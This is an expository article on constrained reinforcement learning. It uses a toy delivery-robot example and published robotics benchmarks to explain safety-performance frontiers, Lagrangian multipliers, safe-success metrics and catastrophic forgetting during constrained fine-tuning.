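# Safety-performance trade-offs and catastrophic forgetting when fine-tuning policies to satisfy new constraints

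## Policies, safety costs and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems, that rule is a neural network. Engineers usually first train a policy to do a job, such as walking, driving, stacking blocks or answering questions. Often they later add a limit that was not part of the original training, such as a cap on collisions, a speed limit or a rule against harmful answers, and train the same network further until it respects the limit. This further training is called *fine-tuning*, and it often makes the policy worse at its job. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since a robot that must obey a speed limit will sometimes arrive late. The rest is avoidable, and occurs when training erases skills unrelated to the limit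 (*catastrophic forgetting*) or teaches the policy to avoid behaviour that the limit allows. Separating the unavoidable loss from the avoidable loss requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### Return, advantage and the policy gradient

An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish: one trip across a room, one reply to one question. At each step $t$ the policy receives a state $s_t$, draws an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r_t$. The *return* of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of those rewards,

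$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over many episodes run with $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A delivery robot has to cross room A. It can take a fast route past a hazard, which always gets it across in time, or a slow route around the hazard, which gets it across in time on 70% of trips. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so without discounting the expected return is the probability of success. The trained robot takes the fast route with probability 0.9, so its expected return is $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$.

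To improve a policy, a training algorithm needs to know which actions helped. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state: $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after first taking action $a$ there. In room A the fast route has an advantage of $1.0 - 0.97 = +0.03$ and the slow route $0.7 - 0.97 = -0.27$. Policy-gradient training runs the policy, estimates these advantages (written $\hat A_t$) and moves the network's weights $\theta$ along

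$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

The update makes each sampled action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If training continued on reward alone, the robot would eventually take the fast route every time.

A common version is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simple way to reuse each batch of data for several gradient steps. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so moving the probability further brings no extra gain in that update. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the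 clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective with no limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it left the robot performing much worse than an untrained one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate, with little compute, a trust region, which is the set of policies close enough to the current one for its data to predict their performance.

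### Adding a budget

Reward measures only how well the job went. To express a limit, the designer records a second number at each step, the *safety cost* $c_t$, which measures violation. The standard way to combine the two is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state in essentially this form:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

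The *budget* $d$ is the highest expected total safety cost allowed. Lowering $d$ *tightens* the constraint. A problem can have several safety costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose the robot in room A records a cost of 1 for a trip on which it clips the hazard and 0 for a clean trip. On the fast route it clips the hazard 40% of the time but still arrives, so the expected cost of that route is 0.4. The slow route has a cost of 0. The trained policy takes the fast route 90% of the time, so its expected cost is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. The building's owner now sets a budget of 0.1 for the expected cost.

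We can also calculate advantages for costs, which here are $0.4 - 0.36 = +0.04$ for the fast route and $0 - 0.36 = -0.36$ for the slow route. Unlike a positive reward advantage, a positive cost advantage marks an action that training should make less frequent, as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. So at the robot's only choice in room A, the fast route is better for reward but the slow route is better for safety.

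A separate cost signal is useful because subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed rate can fail to favor the best policy within a budget. Suppose we subtract $\lambda$ units of reward per unit of cost and then use ordinary training. In room A, the fast route is then worth $1 - 0.4\lambda$ and the slow one 0.7, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 0.75$. At any lower rate, the robot learns to take the fast route every time, at a cost of 0.4. At any higher rate, it learns to take the slow route every time, and success drops to 0.7. A budget of 0.1 permits some use of the fast route, but no fixed rate makes a mixture of the two routes better than both always taking the fast one and always taking the slow one.

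The cliff also appears in real training runs. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised reward and incurred massive costs, but with a coefficient of 5 it minimised cost and never learned to earn any reward.

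Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general reason. A designer usually knows what level of safety is acceptable, but has no formula that converts this level into the right penalty and that anyone could check before training. They add that even a penalty which yields a safe policy at the end of training does nothing to guarantee safe behaviour along the way. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, uses a self-driving car as its illustration. With a fixed fine per collision and high enough pay per trip, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it. (Lagrangian methods do roughly this, with an adjustable rate called a multiplier.)

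Even when cost is separate from reward, somebody has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that the separation only moves the problem of stating what one wants from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that the cost function can be wrong, but conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a cost for striking a person makes sense whatever the robot is building. Separate records also help in fine-tuning, because an engineer can see whether a fall in return came with any fall in cost, which a single blended score would not show.

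### An average or a guarantee

The budget in a CMDP applies to an average, so a robot with a budget of 0.1 in room A satisfies the constraint even if it clips the hazard on one trip in ten. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a constraint soft and reserves "hard" for one that the system must never violate.

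Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of the strict ones requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big] = 1.$$

Under this rule, the same limit of 0.1 bars the robot from ever using the fast route in room A, because a single clip adds 1 to the safety cost.

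The chance constraint lies between the two and caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues link it to the expected-cost form using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number also caps the probability. Capping the probability, however, does not guarantee the same cap on the expected number. A robot that gets stuck against a wall for 40 steps on one trip in twenty is unsafe on only 5% of trips but averages two unsafe steps per trip.

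*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the inequality to define a cost function. For an episode of $T+1$ states and a tolerated violation probability $\delta$, each unsafe state has cost $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe state has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe states at or below $\delta$, and so the probability of any violation too. With discounting, the guarantee holds only up to an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the probability limit, so even when training works as intended, the policy may give up behaviour that the limit would have allowed.

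The expected-cost form remains one of the most popular. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that cost adds up over an episode exactly as reward does, so existing methods for estimating returns work for it unchanged. A report that a fine-tuned policy "satisfies the constraint" often means only that its average cost was within the budget.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Fine-tuning changes action probabilities, and the usual measure of the change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions,

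$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that some way into fine-tuning the robot takes each route in room A with probability 0.5, where it used to take the fast one with probability 0.9. The divergence of the new policy from the old is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51.$$

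Most of it comes from the slow route, which has become five times as likely. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so papers have to state which order they use. For comparison, Schulman and colleagues report that the first PPO update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, moved the policy by about 0.02.

A real policy has a separate distribution in every state, and training methods generally average the divergence over the states the policy visits during data collection. A state that never appears in the fine-tuning data therefore adds nothing to the average, however much the policy has changed there. A method that limits each update relative to the previous policy can also let the policy move far from its starting point over hundreds of updates.

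### Why fine-tune at all

Simulated robots often learn their task directly by reinforcement learning, while larger systems go through more stages. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a verbal instruction to actions. Developers first pretrain the visual and language parts on web images and text. They then train the model to imitate human-guided demonstrations by raising the probability it gives to the demonstrator's action. Some add a round of training on preferences between outcomes. Language models go through a comparable sequence, and developers usually push for harmless answers in the late stages while trying to keep the helpful ones. For any of these systems, the *reference policy* is the trained policy as it stood before the new constraint,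 and any loss of performance is relative to it.

Teams do not start again when a rule changes, largely because the early stages of training are so large. RT-1, an early policy of this kind, learned from over 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, learned from 970,000 episodes from a collection that 21 institutions contributed to. Repeating that work because one site has lowered its speed limit would be disproportionate. According to Li and colleagues, even updating all the weights of such a model is too expensive for most deployments, and the standard practice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves most of the original weights frozen.

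Sometimes a policy cannot be trained in advance for the conditions it will face. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that learns in an approximation of Mars and then meets unfamiliar terrain, changing weather and wear on its own parts. It has to adapt on Mars without damaging itself, and it should not have to relearn terrain it has already mastered.

The delivery robot has a small version of this last problem. The network that steers it across room A also steers it across room B, which contains no hazard and where the reference policy succeeds with probability 0.90. The new budget of 0.1 applies only to room A, and the engineers fine-tune only on trips across that room. To meet the budget, expected cost in room A has to fall from 0.36 to 0.1 or less, and success there may have to fall below 0.97. Because the network uses the same weights in both rooms, these updates can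 also change what the robot does in room B. The budget requires no change in room B, so it cannot explain a drop in success there below 0.90 after fine-tuning.

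## How much performance a constraint must cost

In room A, where the budget does apply, let $p$ be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Its expected success is $0.7 + 0.3p$ and its expected cost is $0.4p$. A budget of 0.1 requires $0.4p \le 0.1$, so $p$ is at most 0.25 and expected success is at most 0.775. The reference policy succeeded with probability 0.97, so meeting the budget lowers the probability of success by at least 0.195.

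### The frontier

The same calculation for every possible budget gives a curve, the *frontier*:

$$J^*(d) = \max_{\pi \,:\, J_C(\pi) \le d} J_R(\pi).$$

$J^*(d)$ is the best return any policy can reach with an expected total cost of at most $d$. In room A it equals $0.7 + 0.75d$ for budgets up to 0.4. Above 0.4 it stays at 1.0 because the robot already takes the fast route every time.

Lowering $d$ can never raise the frontier, because a tighter budget can only remove policies from the allowed set. For example, every policy with an expected cost below 0.1 also has an expected cost below 0.2, so the best policy under the tighter budget cannot outperform the best under the looser one.

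The frontier is also concave, which means that each cut in the budget lowers the best return by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. Suppose room A had a third route with success 0.9 and expected cost 0.1. Cutting the budget from 0.4 to 0.1 would then lower the best success from 1.0 to 0.9, a loss of 1/3 per unit of budget. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0 would lower the best success from 0.9 to 0.7, a loss of 2 per unit.

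The frontier is concave because policies can be mixed. If a fair coin toss before each trip chooses between the best policy for a budget of 0 and the best policy for a budget of 0.4, the expected cost is at most 0.2 and the expected return is the average of the two policies' returns. The best policy for a budget of 0.2 must do at least as well as this mixture, so the frontier cannot fall below the straight line between any two of its points.

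A robot that tosses a coin before each trip must remember the result, which an ordinary policy does not do. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single policy can match the mixture without this memory. The paper describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, giving later visits less weight. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and the average of two policies' frequencies always belongs to some third policy. That third policy therefore has the same return and cost as the mixture.

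Mixing helps only because the limit applies to an average over trips. If the limit has to hold on every trip, the frontier in room A is a step. A single clip counts as 1 toward the limit, so success stays at 0.7 for any limit below 1 and jumps to 1.0 at a limit of 1.

### The slope as a price

Lagrangian methods replace the budget with a price. For a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, they maximise

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

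The best policy within the budget has an $L$ of at least $J^*(d)$, because $L$ includes its full return plus a possible bonus for unused budget. The maximum of $L$ is therefore never below $J^*(d)$. Paternain and colleagues proved that the maximum equals $J^*(d)$ for the best multiplier, $\lambda^*$, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget.

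It follows that $\lambda^*$ is the slope of the frontier. Take any other budget $d'$ and the best policy for it. This policy scores at least $J^*(d') - \lambda^*(d' - d)$, and no policy scores above $J^*(d)$, so

$$J^*(d') \le J^*(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$ that meets the frontier at $d$. The frontier never rises above this line, so the line is a tangent. In room A the slope is 0.75, so success rises by 0.75 per unit of budget, and loosening the budget from 0.1 to 0.12 would raise success by 0.015. The two routes tied at this same rate when we subtracted cost from reward. Where the frontier has a corner, as it does at 0.1 in the version with three routes, any multiplier between the slopes on either side works. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a problem that minimises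 a cost instead of maximising a return.

A multiplier that has settled during training therefore estimates how much performance would be lost by tightening the budget slightly, which is useful to whoever sets it. It does not necessarily identify the policy to use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point in general, and the tie in room A is an example, because at a multiplier of 0.75 every mixture of the two routes has the same score, including mixtures that break the budget.

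### Unavoidable and avoidable drops

The frontier splits the fall in return after fine-tuning into two parts:

$$J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_R(\pi_{\text{ft}}) = \underbrace{J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J^*(d)}_{\text{unavoidable drop}} + \underbrace{J^*(d) - J_R(\pi_{\text{ft}})}_{\text{avoidable drop}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned one. Suppose the fine-tuned robot takes the slow route on every trip across room A, and its success falls from 0.97 to 0.70. The budget accounts for 0.195 of this 0.27 drop. The other 0.075 is over-conservatism, because the robot could have taken the fast route on a quarter of its trips and stayed within the budget.

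The split makes sense only if the fine-tuned policy meets the budget. A robot that takes the fast route half the time has a success of 0.85 and an avoidable drop of −0.075, but it achieves this only by exceeding the budget, with an expected cost of 0.2, twice the limit.

The unavoidable drop can legitimately be negative when the reference policy was not the best available. If the original robot had taken the fast route on only 10% of trips, its success would have been 0.73 at a cost of 0.04. The budget of 0.1 permits a success of 0.775, so an engineer could impose the limit and improve the robot in the same round of fine-tuning. This should be common among policies trained by imitating demonstrations, since such training does not guarantee the highest return. In room B, which the budget does not affect, the unavoidable drop is also zero or negative, so any fall below 0.90 counts as avoidable.

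Outside toy examples, nobody knows $J^*(d)$. Researchers usually train policies at several budgets and plot the results, and sometimes the plot has the expected shape. In *HASARD* (2025), a safety benchmark in which agents learn from camera images, a Lagrangian version of PPO stayed close to each budget and earned less reward at the tighter ones. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), by contrast, a policy trained with a Lagrangian method on a simulated racing task at budgets of 35, 25 and 15 exceeded the budget by more as it was tightened. Because the method failed to enforce the constraint, we can learn little from those results about how much reward a policy must give up to satisfy it.

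Even a clean plot gives only a lower bound on the frontier, because a better training method may find better policies. *SHAPO* (2026), which modifies the policy update of existing methods, reports more return for the same cost in every setting where it varied the hyperparameters of Lagrangian methods. Some of the apparent trade-off with the original updates was therefore avoidable. If one policy within the budget earns more return than another, the weaker policy's shortfall is avoidable. When no better policy is known, the remaining loss may be unavoidable, or a better method may reduce it.

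### Do safety and success conflict?

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark tasks as ones where high reward usually brings more cost, so satisfying the constraint means sacrificing some reward. Several groups working on robot arms argue that a policy can satisfy the constraint without losing reward. Whether there is a trade-off depends on the task.

A speed limit clearly conflicts with performance when a robot earns reward for covering ground. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of such tasks, in which simulated walking robots earn more reward by moving faster but incur cost for moving too fast. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) sets the limit at half the top speed a robot reaches after ordinary PPO training, and charges a cost of 1 for each step above it. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000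 steps and the budget is 25, without discounting. A robot that runs at its old top speed for 25 steps and at half that speed for the other 975 covers about 51% of the distance it would cover at full speed, and no training method can recover the rest. Return can fall less than distance, though, because a high score on these tasks does not depend on speed alone (*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, 2023).

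An obstacle on a table is different, because hitting it may also spoil the task. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls safety a prerequisite for success in cluttered scenes. In its experiments, unprotected policies knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object the robot was supposed to pick up. When the researchers added a filter that corrects unsafe actions, average task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%.

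This is good evidence that the two goals can coincide, but the test scenes made that likely. Hu and colleagues started from a benchmark where the arm rarely hits anything, and placed obstacles beside the target or directly in the arm's path. Even so, success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. They observed that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, from which it could not resume the task.

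In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the more careful claim that safety and success need not conflict when the task can be completed in ways that satisfy the safety requirement. In other words, the frontier is then flat all the way down to a budget of zero. Their experiments on a real arm clearly separate whether such ways exist from whether a particular policy can follow one.

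In one of their tasks the arm had to close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. A VLA model called π0.5, trained on direct motions, closed the drawer in 45% of 20 trials and hit the obstacle in all of them. Adding a safety filter removed every collision, but success fell to 5%. The researchers then trained the model on the same number of demonstrations, this time including many that went over the obstacle or around it on either side. With the same filter, success was 90%, again without a collision.

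The 90% result shows that the entire fall from 45% to 5% was avoidable, and that the model could perform better under the constraint than it had without it. The fall alone would therefore have overstated the performance loss that safety requires. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the difference between 5% and 90% is 17 trials. A second model, GR00T N1.5, fell less on the same task, from 70% to 40% with the filter alone, and also reached 90% after training on the varied demonstrations.

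Huang and colleagues' condition, that a safe way to complete the task exists, held because they designed the experiments that way. When they tested taller obstacles, for example, they limited the increase to 1.3 times the original height so that enough free space remained. If the only route to the drawer had gone through the obstacle, no demonstrations would have helped. Testing is needed to establish whether the condition holds on ordinary tasks, which nobody designed to include a detour.

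### Successful but unsafe runs

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, provide some of the evidence. They ran existing VLA models on two standard sets of simulated tasks and left the tasks and the definition of success unchanged. While each policy worked, they recorded forces, positions and angles, and afterwards they checked the recordings against eight kinds of limit. Three of these cap contact forces at 200 newtons. The others concern:

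- moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm
- tilting a carried object by more than 15°
- letting a held object slip by 2 cm
- exceeding a joint torque of 87 newton-metres
- the arm touching itself.

Fan and colleagues took the limits from safety standards, hardware specifications and earlier benchmarks, so the behaviour of the tested policies did not influence them. They applied each limit only to tasks that can be done without breaking it. Putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so the tilt limit does not apply to that task.

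Eighteen policies ran 800 episodes each on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks. Fifteen succeeded more than 90% of the time but still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of their episodes. On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, nine policies ran 900 episodes each, and between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful episodes contained a violation.

These results bear on whether a safe way to succeed exists. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues looked for the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. Even this policy had some unsafe successes on 26 tasks, and on 15 of them at least 20% of its successes were unsafe. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke a limit. A sloping frontier would produce this pattern, but the best of a handful of policies may be well short of the best possible one, and none of them was trained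 with a penalty for these violations. Fan and colleagues accept that their figure does not prove that a violation is unavoidable, and add that on some tasks the limit itself may be wrong.

They also found that 58% of failed episodes contained a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones. This fits Hu and colleagues' view that collisions cause tasks to fail, although a difficult scene or a policy error could cause both.

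The percentages depend heavily on the limits chosen. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons cuts the average share of kitchen successes that count as unsafe from 46% to 26%, and lowering it to 100 newtons raises the share to 71%. Many of the force violations are also very short. If a violation counts only when the force stays above 200 newtons for two consecutive control steps (a tenth of a second), 64% of the force violations on the tabletop tasks and 30% of those in the kitchen disappear. Simulated contact forces are also not very accurate. Still, at least 26% of each policy's kitchen successes remain unsafe under this more lenient rule, so the existence of the problem does not depend on one threshold.

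### How the metric changes the answer

Much of the disagreement about conflict comes from measuring different things. *Raw success* counts every completed task. *Safe success* counts only tasks completed in episodes with no violation. *Success at a fixed cost* compares only policies whose average cost is within budget. In room A, a different policy scores best on each measure. Safe success is 0.6 on the fast route, because of the clips, and 0.7 on the slow one.

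| Policy in room A | Raw success | Safe success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (fast route on 90% of trips) | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Best within the budget (fast on 25%) | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.10 |
| Always slow | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The reference policy has the highest raw success, and meeting the budget lowers raw success by 0.195. The policy in the middle row has the highest success at a fixed cost of 0.1. The robot that never takes the fast route, which I called over-conservative by another measure, has the highest safe success. Fine-tuning to meet the budget also raises safe success, from 0.61 to 0.675, so someone who reports only that measure could truthfully say that the constraint did not reduce performance.

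The drawer experiment shows the same effect. The policy without a filter hit the obstacle in every trial, so its safe success was 0%, and any collision-free success would have counted as a gain. Adding only the filter raised safe success to 5% but sharply reduced raw success. The varied demonstrations improved both measures, which makes them much stronger evidence that safety and success can coincide.

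Rankings of real policies change too. The table gives results for five of the nine policies that Fan and colleagues tested on the kitchen tasks, as percentages of all episodes. Safe success here is raw success minus unsafe successes.

| Policy | Raw success | Successful but unsafe | Safe success | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 20.1 | 44.1 |
| π0.5 | 42.3 | 19.8 | 22.5 | 51.2 |
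| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2 | 26.3 | 20.9 | 40.7 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 34.4 | 53.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9 | 37.7 | 44.2 | 50.1 |

GR00T-N1.5 scores higher than π0.5 on raw success but lower on safe success. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first among the nine policies on both measures, but it also has the most unsafe successes and ranks sixth in episodes without a violation. It ran from a separately drawn set of starting positions, so its comparison with the other four is less direct. π0 has the fewest unsafe successes, mainly because it has the fewest successes, and its violations were the most severe of the nine.

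The last column also has a weakness, because a robot that never moves breaks no limits. Fan and colleagues checked for this and found that it barely affected their results. In most combinations of policy and task set, the robot had touched something in every safe failure. The check matters more after fine-tuning against a safety cost, because standing still is then an easy way to satisfy the constraint.

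Simulated-robot studies more often compare returns under a fixed cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues credit a method with a win on a task only if it earns the highest reward among methods whose average cost is below 25. Such a limit can reverse a result. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two older methods earned more reward than the proposed one on speed-limit tasks with two of the robots, but they struggled to find a policy within the cost limit, so this kind of comparison would exclude them. The drawback is that a policy with a cost of 24.9 gets full credit and one with 25.1 gets none.

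Raw success and safe success are more informative together than alone when evaluating a fine-tuned policy. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on one group of tabletop tasks, using 607 pairs of its own successful attempts. Both attempts in a pair started from the same position, but only one was safe, and a form of direct preference optimisation trained the model to favour the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, raw success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%, while safe success rose from 85.0% to 90.5%. The best training run reached 100% raw success and 94.5% safe success on the same 200 test episodes. Choosing the best run afterwards overstates the method's performance, and one percentage point is only two episodes. But that run met the limits more often than the original policy without losing any task success, so there is no sign that meeting the limits required the small average drop in raw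 success.

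## Catastrophic forgetting during constrained fine-tuning

Suppose the engineers fine-tune the delivery robot until it meets its budget exactly, taking the fast route on a quarter of its trips across room A. Its success rate there is 0.775, the best the budget allows, so its performance in room A has not dropped more than necessary. The robot may still have become worse at crossing room B, where no limit applies and it made no trips during fine-tuning.

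### What counts as forgetting

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting as the abrupt loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new tasks, and traces research on it back to 1989. When the new task is a constraint, the definition has to be narrower, because the constraint is supposed to remove some behaviour. Forgetting here means a large loss of an ability learned earlier, caused by later training that neither needed nor tested that ability. To measure it, we can take a set of situations $U$ that the constraint leaves alone and the fine-tuning data leave out, and compare returns there:

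$$F_U = J_U(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_U(\pi_{\text{ft}}).$$

For the robot, $U$ is room B. Taking the fast route less often in room A is not forgetting, because the budget requires it.

Four other things can lower a fine-tuned policy's return, including the unavoidable drop and over-conservatism. Over-conservatism usually leaves part of the budget unused and may leave the skill itself intact.

Training may also have stopped too early. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained VLA models on one simulated task after another. In three of their settings, the final success rate was around five points lower than that of models trained on all the tasks at once. Doubling the training episodes on the weakest task closed the gap, so the cause was too little training.

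Finally, the network may have become worse at learning anything new, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. On one set of tasks, plain sequential training ended at 81.2% average success. Adding elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on changing weights that were important for earlier tasks, lowered average success to 66.1%. Forgetting was below one percentage point in both cases, so the model with the penalty scored lower because it had learned less.

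### Weights shared between situations

We can calculate the robot's loss in room B if we assume a very small network. A *logit* is a probability $p$ rewritten as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value. Let the logit of taking the fast route in room A be $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and let the logit of success in room B be $\theta_2$ plus a constant. The weight $\theta_1$ affects only room A, while $\theta_2$ affects both and might represent how boldly the robot moves in general.

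Cutting the fast route from 0.9 to 0.25 lowers its logit from 2.20 to −1.10, a fall of 3.30. The expected cost is $0.4p$, and its gradient is the same for both weights:

$$\frac{\partial (0.4p)}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial (0.4p)}{\partial \theta_2} = 0.4\,p(1-p).$$

Gradient descent therefore lowers each weight by 1.65. In room B, the logit falls from 2.20 to 0.55, and success falls from 0.90 to about 0.63.

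Lowering $\theta_1$ alone by 3.30 would have met the budget with no loss in room B. Gradient descent instead moves both weights by 1.65, because this harmful solution is closer to the starting weights, at a distance of 2.33 rather than 3.30. The two solutions produce identical behaviour in room A, with the same success, cost and KL divergence from the reference policy, so no measurement there can distinguish them.

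If the robot crosses each room equally often, its overall success falls from 0.935 to about 0.70. The budget accounts for less than 0.10 of that drop, and forgetting accounts for the rest.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two logits with respect to all the weights. For a small step along $g_A$,

$$\frac{\text{change in B's logit}}{\text{change in A's logit}} = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{g_A \cdot g_A}.$$

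In the example, $g_A = (1, 1)$ and $g_B = (0, 1)$, so the ratio is one half. If room A's logit were the sum of ten weights and room B's logit shared only one of them, the ratio would be a tenth and success in room B would fall only to 0.87. If the two gradients were perpendicular, success in room B would not change.

A single update can affect a surprising number of situations. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. One update on 32 recorded steps changed the top-rated action in about 9% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

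Changing the data or the training targets had little effect on this churn, but the churn dropped sharply when training was limited to a linear function. Much of the churn is harmless, since each update late in training still changed about 5% of actions after performance had stopped changing. But it shows how much an update can change actions in states it wasn't computed from.

Safety costs may worsen such side effects because they often come from very few states. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, plotted the states of a simulated task and found rewards spread evenly among them, while costs appeared only as isolated points or small clusters. A Lagrangian method multiplies these sparse costs by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$, the cost in room A pushes the fast route's logit down about 13 times as hard as the reward pushes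 it up.

If the robot overshoots and takes the fast route on only 5% of trips, its success rate is 0.715 in room A, not far below the best possible, but 0.41 in room B. An engineer who looked only at room A would think the robot was just slightly too cautious.

Schaul and colleagues trained only on rewards, so we can only infer that safety gradients spread through a network in the same way. But the calculation for the two rooms is the same whether the gradient comes from a reward or a cost.

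### States the policy stops visiting

In reinforcement learning, the policy determines its own training data. When its behaviour changes, so do the states it visits, and states it no longer reaches produce no updates that could correct its behaviour there. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central failure of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, especially when the new objective is narrow compared with the model's original range of behaviour.

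The most detailed study of this problem is *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, by Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024). They divide the states of a task into CLOSE states, which the policy visits from the start of fine-tuning, and FAR states, which it can reach only by passing through the CLOSE ones. A pre-trained policy may be good at the FAR states but lose that ability while it trains on the CLOSE ones.

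This can happen in two ways. In a *state coverage gap*, pre-training included only the FAR states. For example, a robot arm that can move objects but has never opened a drawer now has to take an object out of one. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can do the whole task. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the FAR states.

One of their toy examples has only two weights. An agent on a line must walk right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its probability of stepping right is $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts a logit to a probability and the observation $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back. The agent is pre-trained only on the way back.

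If the agent has learned to walk left mainly through the bias $b$, it has to change $b$ to learn the way out, and so it forgets the way back. If it has learned through the weight $w$, the change in the sign of the observation $o$ already makes it walk right on the way out, so it has little to unlearn. Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting with smaller values of $c$, which lead the agent to rely on $b$. Forgetting also increased with the distance to the apple, because the agent reached the apple less often and so had less practice at returning.

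#### A robot arm with four stages

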